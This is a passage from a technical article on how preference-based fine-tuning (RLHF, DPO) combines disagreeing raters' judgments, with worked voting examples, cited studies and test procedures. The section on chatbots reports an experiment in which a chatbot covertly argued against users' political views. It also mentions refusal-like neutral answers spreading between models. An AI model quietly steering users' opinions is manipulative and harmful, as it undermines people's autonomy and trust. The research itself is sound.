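| Equal probabilities | 35%, 40%, 25% | 20%, 79%, 1% | almost always 5 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 81%, 12%, 7% | 67%, 33%, 0.3% | almost always 5 |

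The votes are the same in every cell. When the three responses start out equally likely, weak optimisation leaves a mixture of all three. Optimisation a hundred times stronger produces the same response in all but about one in 750,000 answers. With the skewed starting model, the response at 1 stays the most common answer until β falls below about 0.065.

Halpern and colleagues point out that even with a skewed start, the ratios of each response's final probability to its starting probability follow the Borda order. In the skewed case with β at 0.1, the response at 5 more than triples its share, the response at 1 loses about a sixth of its share, and the response at 9 loses nearly all of it.

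They also warn that strong optimisation magnifies small errors in the scores. In the group with 51 raters at 1, the response at 1 leads the one at 5 by only 111 Borda points to 109. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy gives the response at 1 in 56% of cases when β is 0.1 and in 94% when β is 0.01. A few unrepresentative raters could therefore decide which response the policy gives 94% of the time.

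### Preference collapse and its proposed cures

With only two responses, the fitted scores reproduce the vote exactly, and the formula simplifies to

final odds = starting odds × (vote odds)^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result. Citing work from 2022 to 2024, the paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote odds to a power between 10 and 100. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a response that 80% of raters prefer makes up 99.9999% of the answers. A response that 51% prefer makes up 60% of the answers when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.01.

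Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They emphasise that even when β is 1, the policy matches the raters' vote split only if the starting model wrote both responses equally often. If it wrote A nine times as often as B, and 60% of raters prefer B, the trained policy still writes A 86% of the time. They prove that a whole family of alternative distance measures leaves this bias in place.

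They then sampled pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative probability for one response over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length partly explains this, because the exact wording of a long response is almost always less probable than that of a short one. So a response's low relative probability doesn't show that the starting model rarely expressed the opinion in that response.

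Their remedy is to make each response's probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the vote when there are two responses. They prove that adding −log π(y) to the score achieves this, and that no other term does, apart from constants that don't affect training. Its average is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Training then maximises average score plus entropy, and the formula no longer includes the starting model.

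In the running example, this gives 35%, 40% and 25% whatever the starting model. That isn't proportional representation, because the response scoring 5 gets 25% when only 15% of the raters rank it first. With three or more responses, the method matches the reward model's scores, which may not reflect how many people favour each response.

Applied directly to language, the method spreads probability over the vast number of possible meaningless texts. The OPT model trained this way produced unreadable output. Its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each successive word is) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy term only for responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

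This version reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. However, the best OPT model's responses were about twice as long as the standard model's, and their entropy was slightly lower, so they were no more varied. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the policy also agreed more closely with people.

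Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into its two parts. One rewards entropy, with weight α, and the other rewards responses that the starting model finds likely, with weight β. The best policy is then proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Standard training is the case where α equals β. In the running example, setting α to 1 and β to 0.1 turns a starting model of 80%, 10% and 10% into a policy of 40%, 37% and 23%, which removes most of the initial skew.

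Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, using preference data that included human comparisons from HH-RLHF. It gave a better balance of variety and quality than direct preference optimization with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest problems in a school mathematics test, it outperformed standard direct preference optimization by 10%. On easier problems, the standard method did best. An α of 1 also reduced quality, so they recommend a value between full proportionality and standard training. Some of the disagreement in their data was probably noise, which favouring the majority helps filter out.

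Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the Kullback-Leibler penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula for the best policy supports the second explanation, since increasing the penalty's weight, β, always brings the policy closer to the starting model. But Slocum and colleagues are right that a single number cannot control both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model.

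### How shared parameters can reverse a unanimous preference

The scores can also be wrong in ways that vote counts wouldn't predict. When every rater prefers one response to another, a Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each response always scores the preferred response higher, because it has more Borda points. But in a real reward model the scores share parameters, so improving the prediction for one pair can worsen the prediction for another.

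The simplest case is a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features. Suppose the model uses two features, length and warmth, both measured from a neutral baseline. For 70 of 100 raters, length has a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3. The other 30 care only about length, with a weight of −1, so they prefer shorter responses.

| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to the 70 | Value to the 30 | Borda points | Fitted score |
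|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 210 | 1.035 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 170 | 0.694 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| D | −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 160 | −0.008 |

All 100 raters prefer D to C, but the fitted weights, about 0.34 for length and 0.35 for warmth, rank D below C. D would rank higher only if the weight on warmth were more than twice the weight on length. The other five comparisons involve much larger differences in the features, so they largely determine the weights. C and D are so close together that getting their order wrong barely worsens the fit.

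In this example, the reversal would hardly affect the policy. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would write C about 9% more often than D, but it would write A tens of thousands of times as often as either. A reversal affects the policy more when both responses score near the top.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can happen with the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. Models fitted with these losses can also contradict majorities even when a linear model could match them all. Training on majority labels does not solve the problem, because they also showed that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They designed a rule that respects unanimous preferences, and also respects majorities when a linear model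 can match them all. It fills the ranking one place at a time and checks that some set of weights could produce it. The rule assumes that each rater's own ranking fits a linear model.

Making the reward model more flexible does not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that it persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if their parameters are suitably bounded. However, the counterexamples grow with the model, and the one for a polynomial of degree 10 has 112 responses. For a fixed list of responses, a flexible enough model can score each one separately and avoid the reversal, so the theorem doesn't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake.

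Unanimity is rare among many raters, but Hollender and Kraiczy note that it is more likely when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. The trained model could then score a response above one that is both more helpful and less toxic. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the compared responses differ by the same amount and equally often in every direction of the feature space. A developer could get closer to this condition by choosing comparisons more evenly, although the model can still score a response above one that most voters prefer.

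Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured such reversals in data from the Habermas Machine experiments, where groups of five people each ranked four statements. A linear Bradley-Terry model fitted to the rankings from 500 groups at a time reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences. A method that directly penalises reversals cut these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the comparisons used for fitting, so the results don't show how well either method handles new statements. They also didn't train a policy.

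Richer features let a reward model detect more disagreements. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable loss into the part caused by treating different responses as the same and the part caused by majority preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. They argue that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In their tests on synthetic data and human preferences, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

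Their own example shows why this is a weak argument for simpler features. Three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the vote. A model whose features are identical for the first and third responses must give those two the same score. The best fit gives all three equal scores even when the features distinguish them, because the votes are symmetrical, so both models predict 50% for every pair and have the same total loss. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, richer features cannot make the total loss worse, since the model could leave them unused. The best results at moderate sizes therefore probably reflect limited data or imperfect fitting. Dong and colleagues do show that better features cannot remove a cycle, and that direct preference optimization has the same limitation.

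### Direct preference optimization when raters differ

Direct preference optimization combines votes without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the score difference between two responses:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b))

The method puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to predict the raters' choices as well as possible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with unlimited data, the ratio of final to starting probability follows the Borda order. In the running example, ideal direct training would therefore produce the same policies as the two-stage method.

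It also depends in the same way on which responses raters compare. In one example from the paper, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, the second response has the highest ratio of final to starting probability. At 4%, the first response has the highest ratio, even though both groups' values are unchanged and the amount of data is unlimited.

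Another example involves summaries of different lengths. The last two rows assume equal starting probabilities and a β of 0.1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first third of raters | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the second third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the last third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Best policy for average value | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Direct preference optimization | 32% | 36% | 32% |

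The paper calls this promoting mediocrity, since no group strongly favours the medium summary. But the last third of raters value only that summary, and the policy with the highest average value almost never produces it. Max-min would choose the medium summary every time.

A developer who does want average value needs some information about who made each judgment. The paper proposes a correction that uses two judgments from the same rater to estimate how much raters' preferences vary on each pair. Where they vary widely, the overall vote share is a poor guide to the average strength of preference, so the correction adjusts the predicted share to account for the variation. The correction is approximate, but the developer doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to.

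### A checklist for separating aggregation from optimisation

1. **Count the votes directly.** Apply the intended rule to the raters' judgments and compare the resulting order with the reward model's scores. If they differ, the problem began before policy training.
2. **Fit a separate score to each response.** If this restores the intended order, shared parameters caused the difference. If not, check the loss, the choice of raters and how often they compared each pair.
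3. **Compare the answers before and after training.** Sample many answers from both models and sort them by position, since exact wordings rarely repeat. Divide each position's final share by its starting share. If the ratios don't follow the order of the scores, the policy has not reached the optimum for those scores.
4. **Change β and keep the scores fixed.** If one position takes over only when β is small, strong optimisation has turned a modest lead into dominance.
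5. **Change the starting model and keep the scores and β fixed.** If the most common position changes too, it owed its place at least partly to the starting model.
6. **Measure how concentrated the answers are.** *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) divides excess concentration into a part due to the training objective and a part due to imperfect fitting. One measure is the chance that two sampled answers take the same position. In the running example, this is 38.5% if the answers match the raters' first choices and 66.4% under the best policy for a β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities. If the trained model's figure is 80%, about 28 points of the excess come from the objective and 14 from imperfect fitting. More data or better optimisation can reduce only the 14.

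## Test where the trained model has landed

A policy can follow its reward model exactly and still give answers far from what its raters wanted. To check for this, a developer has to place the raters and the model's answers on the same scale.

### A test procedure

1. For each prompt, write one response for each side of an issue and one in between. Ask every rater to rank all three, and to repeat some rankings later so that the noise can be measured.
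2. Check that a single line fits the rankings. If it does, nobody should rank the middle response last. If many raters do, the prompt needs more than one axis.
3. Work out what each rule predicts, and keep the prompts on which the predictions differ. The group with 45, 15 and 40 raters at 1, 4.9 and 9 is no use here, because its three centres almost coincide. With 51, 9 and 40 raters, the median is 1, the mean is 4.55 and the minimax centre is 5.
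4. Sample many answers to each prompt from both the starting model and the trained one, and place them relative to the three written responses. With 100 answers, a share near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. With 400, the uncertainty is about five.
5. Compare the whole distribution of answers with the predictions, including its spread.
6. Retrain from the same starting model under another rule. Keep the raters, responses, distance penalty and number of training steps the same, and repeat each run several times.
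7. Train one more copy on labels that all favour one side. If its answers don't move, the pipeline could not have revealed a difference between rules.

The table shows why the fifth step needs the spread. It uses the 51/9/40 group and a starting model that gives the response at 1 in 80% of its answers and the responses at 5 and 9 in 10% each.

| What training did | Answers at 1, 5 and 9 | Mean | Standard deviation |
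|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80%, 10%, 10% | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Followed the majority | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Chose the compromise | 0%, 100%, 0% | 5.00 | 0 |
| Gave each camp its share | 51%, 9%, 40% | 4.56 | 3.79 |

The last two models have similar means but very different spreads. Errors in placing the answers make the spread look larger than it is. If an AI judge wrongly moves 15% of answers from 5 to the two ends of the scale, half to each, a model that always answers 5 will seem to have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Running the judge on the written responses, whose positions are known, shows how large this error is.

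### Retraining on the same human ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did something close to the sixth step with real people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany, and each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts. Participants used a five-point scale to rate each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

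The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The label count in the last row is an estimate based on raters disagreeing about roughly 85% of responses.

| How the researchers merged ratings | Labels | Change in toxicity |
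|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Took the average, rounded to the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But keeping every rating also supplied three times as many labels. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both produce one label per response, and averaging still reduced toxicity by 0.071 more.

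Even that gap is weak evidence against majority rule. Three raters with five options will often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This may be why their majority labels worked little better than a single rater's. A developer could repeat the test with larger panels and include each majority label once for each rater, so that both versions have the same amount of data.

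Another experiment compared models trained on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

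Conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness. One possible explanation is that training has less to correct when raters are already satisfied. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more as liberal and White participants do. The judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but only two experts took part, and they checked only 50 responses.

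Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained only on conservatives' ratings therefore still depends on how the developer combines them.

The choice of algorithm had a larger effect than the choice of group. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

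None of these results shows where a model falls on a spatial axis. Toxicity is a quality to reduce, so a lower score doesn't show whether the model moved towards the mean rater or the median one. The researchers also set the models to give the same answer every time, so there is no spread in the answers to measure.

### Raters and models on the same two axes

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) placed people and models on the same scale. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose a favourite from four responses to each. Three of the responses represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model.

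The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. They then had 21 models answer the same prompts. A judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. The judge was right on 80 to 91% of the responses whose positions the researchers already knew.

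In every country, people's scores centred near "balanced", with many people in each of the four quadrants. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. To measure the overlap, Zhang and colleagues counted the people who scored at or above the models' lowest score on each axis, and found that 41% did.

If these models had followed the median person in the survey, their answers would have been near the middle. But the people surveyed did not train the models, so the gap between the models' answers and the median cannot show which voting rule the developers used.

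Human scores near the middle are also hard to interpret. Each person's score on a dimension is based on roughly seven choices, and someone choosing at random would average about 0.5. A score near the middle could therefore reflect a preference for balanced answers, inconsistent choices, or a preference for traditional answers on some prompts and secular ones on others. Counting choices prompt by prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

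Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training could move a model along these axes. When they sampled four responses in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30%. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on both kinds of set, using prompts from the PRISM collection. The GPT-4o judge always preferred the response closer to one chosen value, so the labels were as one-sided as those in the seventh step. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, even when the samples came from 21 different models. With varied samples, they won about 70 to 90% of the time.

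The same AI judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment is weak evidence about human raters. But it shows that which responses are in the data can matter more than the rule. If nearly all of them take one position, even unanimous votes may not move a model away from it.

The researchers then used varied responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset can be used to study how real votes on the same responses divide.

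People chose a favourite from four responses and did not rank the rest, which limits the rules a developer can compare. Suppose a developer turns each choice into three pairs, with the favourite beating each of the other responses. If f(a) is the share of people who choose response a, then a wins f(a)/(f(a) + f(b)) of its recorded pairs with b. The Bradley-Terry model fits these win rates exactly by scoring each response at the logarithm of its share, so it ranks the responses by plurality, not Borda. With 45, 15 and 40 raters, this method would put the response at 1 first, although the response at 5 wins when raters compare every pair.

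### How often the choice of rule changes the winner

*Hidden Consensus* measured how often picking one winner discards another popular response. Each of 107 prompts went to three of 20 participants in Malaysia, who could mark any number of its three responses as acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more judges.

The paper attributes this to different but equally valid viewpoints. For example, one person might accept 1957 as the year Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent then, while another might accept 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Participants' written reasons support this explanation for some of the discarded responses.

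However, the headline figure mostly reflects how easily participants approved responses. They approved 65% of all responses. If each judgment were random and independent, with that chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. When approval had to be unanimous, 21.5% of prompts had at least two approved responses, compared with about 18% expected from random judgments.

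Ties also affected the result. Two or more responses shared first place on 41% of the prompts. The paper reports 57 wins for response A, 36 for B and 14 for C, even though B received the most approvals overall. Breaking ties alphabetically would produce roughly this pattern. The study did not compare voting rules or train a model.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) compared plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff and the Copeland rule, using juries of 30 simulated people. Each juror ranked responses according to six moral values, including care, equality and respect for authority. Freedman set these values by hand to resemble those of people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The juries voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 random draws of jurors.

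All four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three with jurors from all three centuries. In the other two mixed cases, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century jury's favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century jury's. The simulated 20th-century values lie, on average, between those of the other two centuries, so the rules divided between an outer and a middle response, as in the 45/15/40 example.

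The results only partly support Freedman's suggestion that the rule may matter more when jurors are diverse. Jurors from the 20th century agreed with one another almost as little as mixed jurors did, yet all four rules chose the same response on every question. The only two times the rules chose different responses for a single-century jury, the jurors were from the 21st century and agreed with one another much more. The rule's effect probably depends on how jurors' views line up with the available responses, as well as on how much the jurors disagree.

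The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. On the marriage question, instant runoff's most frequent choice for the mixed jury won in only 41% of the draws. These results come from three questions and invented jurors, so they can't be used to estimate how often rules disagree in general.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of combining people's individual scoring rules. They used three datasets of real preferences, including one about distributing donated food, but none about language models. They tested whether each group agreed with at least its proportional share of the resulting pairwise rankings. In the original data, people weighed the considerations similarly and every method passed easily. When the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, the methods' results clearly differed.

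Before training, a developer can apply several rules to each prompt's votes in their own data and count how often the winners differ. If the winners differ on only 2% of prompts, a retraining experiment should focus on those prompts, because an average over all prompts would hide the effect.

### Other causes of a model's opinions

Two studies from 2023 compared language models' answers with public opinion surveys. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) described one possible goal, distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the spread of views in a population. It also presented evidence that standard alignment might move models away from this goal. But a finished model's answers reflect every stage of its training, so comparing them with a survey cannot isolate the effect of the rule for combining raters' judgments.

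In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during training. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

The first stage, training on example answers, had a large effect. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the neutral share of one Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed the neutral share and raised support by 15 points.

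Both results match the examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat material was neutral and 67% of Alpaca's was supportive. A model can therefore take a middle position that didn't come from a vote. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to give neutral, refusal-like answers. If so, one company's policy on contested questions can spread to other developers' models through example answers.

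The researchers next trained the models on two popular preference datasets. Support on climate change rose by 20 points with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 27 with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization. The researchers concluded that the training changed the models' positions little, but that is true only for some topics. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses differed more in style than in opinion, so the votes carried little information about politics.

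They also created 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When every label favoured the supportive response, one Llama model's support on immigration rose by 53 points with direct preference optimization and 15 with SimPO, but did not change with PPO. Weakening PPO's distance penalty allowed larger shifts. All the labels agreed, so these differences could not have come from the voting rule.

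The base model affects the trained model even when the data, loss and training settings are the same. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, fitted Bradley-Terry reward models starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, then used them to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based model favored words about relationships, such as "love".

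With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two. Raters probably compared few of these one-word answers directly, so the scores depend on how each model generalises, which the Borda theorem does not cover. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these reward models, so it is unknown how large the effect would be on full answers.

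Rater instructions can matter just as much, as the gap between Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness reward models showed. A developer has to change one cause at a time to separate their effects, and repeat the comparison of rules on more than one base model. The developer also needs to test the model before and after adding any written principles, hidden instructions or filters to isolate the effect of company policy. Outsiders usually can't run these tests because they see only the finished product.

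### Which spatial predictions have been tested

The experiments with human ratings measured qualities such as toxicity, while the experiments that predicted a particular winner used simulated raters. For each prediction, the table lists the most direct test from the studies described so far.

| Prediction | Test on a trained model | Source of the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training can choose a compromise where majority-based training chooses the majority's favourite | Confirmed for one-word answers about colours | Simulated raters |
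| Max-min training helps the worse-served group | Small gain over standard training on balanced data | Simulated raters |
| Near-duplicate responses change which response scores highest | Confirmed for a reward model, but not for a policy | Simulated raters |
| Averaging ratings and taking a majority give different models | Confirmed for toxicity, but not for position | Human raters |
| Averaging positions leads to the mean rater, and majority rule to the median | None | |
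| Recording only favourites draws answers away from the middle | None | |
| A few raters changing sides can switch a model from a compromise to one camp's answer | None | |

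## Retrain on people the model has influenced

The raters in the examples so far never change their minds. But developers retrain their models repeatedly, and some of the people who rate the next version will have used the last one. If its answers have changed their views, the ratings used to train the last version will affect the ratings used to train the next.

*Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* (Mukherjee, 2026) studies this problem for elections. In each round, a rule selects a policy, voters move in response, and the next election uses their new positions.

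### When everyone moves by the same fraction

If the chosen policy is w, a voter at x moves to

x + g(d) × (w − x)

where d is the distance from x to w, and g(d) is the fraction of that distance the voter covers. The simulations also add random shocks and keep voters inside a bounded space.

Suppose the fraction is a constant g. Voters at x and y then move to (1 − g)x + gw and (1 − g)y + gw, and the difference between them is (1 − g)(x − y), which does not depend on the policy w. Every gap between voters shrinks in the same proportion, and the variance is multiplied by (1 − g)² each round. If g is 0.1, disagreement measured by variance falls by 19% a round under any voting rule.

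The rule still determines where people end up. In the table, 51 raters start at 1, nine at 4.9 and 40 at 9, and each moves a tenth of the way towards the model's answer in every round. Majority rule always selects the response at 1, and max-min the one at 5.

| Round | Positions under majority rule | Positions under max-min | Standard deviation under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4.9, 9 | 1, 4.9, 9 | 3.79 |
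| 3 | 1, 3.84, 6.83 | 2.08, 4.93, 7.92 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 1, 2.87, 4.83 | 3.09, 4.95, 6.91 | 1.81 |
| 14 | 1, 1.89, 2.83 | 4.08, 4.98, 5.92 | 0.87 |

By round 14 under majority rule, all 100 raters rank the response at 1 first. By round 7 under max-min, all 100 rank the response at 5 first. Both rules end in unanimous approval, so approval in later rounds is no evidence that the developer chose the right rule at the start.

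### Two camps, when distance matters

The rule affects disagreement once the fraction of the way people move towards a policy depends on their distance d from it. Suppose one camp is at −1, the other is at 1, and the fraction is 1/5 + d/10, so that it is larger when the policy is more distant.

| Policy | Left camp moves | Right camp moves | New positions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the midpoint | 3/10 of 1 | 3/10 of 1 | −0.7 and 0.7 | 7/5 |
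| −1, an endpoint | not at all | 2/5 of 2 | −1 and 0.2 | 6/5 |

The compromise leaves the camps further apart than a policy that gives one side everything it wants. The endpoint policy leaves a gap of 6/5, but only the right camp moves. A policy at 1 would leave the same gap and move only the left camp instead.

Mukherjee proves that in this example, choosing an endpoint in every round leaves the least disagreement of any policies between the camps, after any number of rounds. The gap is the same whether one camp wins every time or the two take turns. A developer who tracks only disagreement could therefore miss that one group has made every concession.

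The comparison reverses if people respond less to distant positions. With a fraction of 2/5 − d/10, the midpoint still leaves a gap of 7/5, but the endpoint leaves 8/5. So whether compromise reduces disagreement faster depends on how people change their minds, which is an empirical question.

### What changed between April and December

The April version of Mukherjee's paper stressed an upper bound on disagreement. Without random shocks, one round multiplies the standard deviation of voters' positions by at most

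1 − m + L × R

Here m is the smallest fraction by which anyone responds, L limits how quickly the fraction can change with distance, and R is the distance from the policy to the farthest voter. A smaller R gives a tighter bound, which seems to favour the minimax centre.

In the two-camp example, m is 1/5 and L is 1/10. The bound guarantees a gap of at most 1.8 for the midpoint and 2 for the endpoint. The actual gaps are 1.4 and 1.2, so both guarantees hold, but the bound ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

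The April version acknowledged that it compared bounds instead of actual outcomes. The December version shows that this distinction also matters for ordinary voting rules. In 64 simulated elections with the same candidates, score voting always elected someone near the centre, while plurality elected a more distant candidate in 63. In a policy space one unit wide, score voting's winner was typically 0.29 closer to the farthest voter, but score voting typically left slightly more variance in the next round.

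The December version also runs paired simulations from identical starting electorates. In each round, one strategy picks the policy closest to the farthest voter, and the other picks the policy expected to leave the lowest variance in the next round. In 21 of 24 runs with camps of unequal size, the second strategy ended with lower overall variance but a wider gap between the main camps. The same happened in 17 of 24 runs with a finer grid of policies, and in six of the eight runs tested on an even finer grid.

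Total variance can fall while the gap between camps widens, because it also includes disagreement within each camp. For two camps containing 70% and 30% of voters, the total equals the average variance inside the camps plus 0.21 times the squared gap. With a gap of 2 and an internal variance of 0.5, the total is 1.34. If the camps move further apart and become more uniform, so that the gap grows to 2.1 and the internal variance falls to 0.3, the total drops to 1.23.

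These are simulations of elections, with no language models or human raters, and the results depend on invented rules for how voters respond. Under one rule, which includes a backlash against the winning policy, only 139 of 1,536 forecast updates reduced disagreement by themselves. Another 607 did so only because the simulation moves voters who would leave the policy space back to its edge.

The candidates can also change between rounds. In one set of plurality elections, they moved towards the average position of their supporters, and the variance of their platforms fell from 0.077 to almost zero. Developers who sample each round's responses from the latest model could have a similar problem, with raters left to choose between nearly identical answers.

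### How much chatbots change opinions

For this feedback loop to occur in training, the model has to change raters' opinions, and their later judgments have to change the model. The best evidence on whether a model changes people's opinions in ordinary use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, some participants received a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

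Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by an average of 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. For someone three points away from the position argued, shifts of those sizes would close under 2% and about 16% of the gap. The steady 10% per round in the earlier table is therefore far too high for occasional remarks, though not for a direct argument.

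Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive version never saw a mention. But infrequent mentions don't fully explain the result. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further.

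In Velez and colleagues' study, the quiet version's effect did not vary with how far people started from the middle of the scale, and the open conversation may have moved people with stronger views less. Because the chatbot argued the opposite side, people further from the middle were also further from its position. If everyone moves the same number of points, those who start further away close a smaller fraction of the gap, and a compromise position would reduce disagreement faster than one at the end of the scale. This is a tentative reading of a small effect.

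*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, found that people who started further from an AI's recommended ranking changed their own rankings more. This is partly because people who start close have little room to move toward the recommendation. The result does not show whether people who start further away close a larger or smaller fraction of the gap.

Chatbots can influence people without being told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six widely used models, most about a policy topic and the rest about travel. After a policy conversation, participants' answers to US political questions changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although some of that was probably ordinary inconsistency. The standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1, which was not clearly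 different from the rise in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

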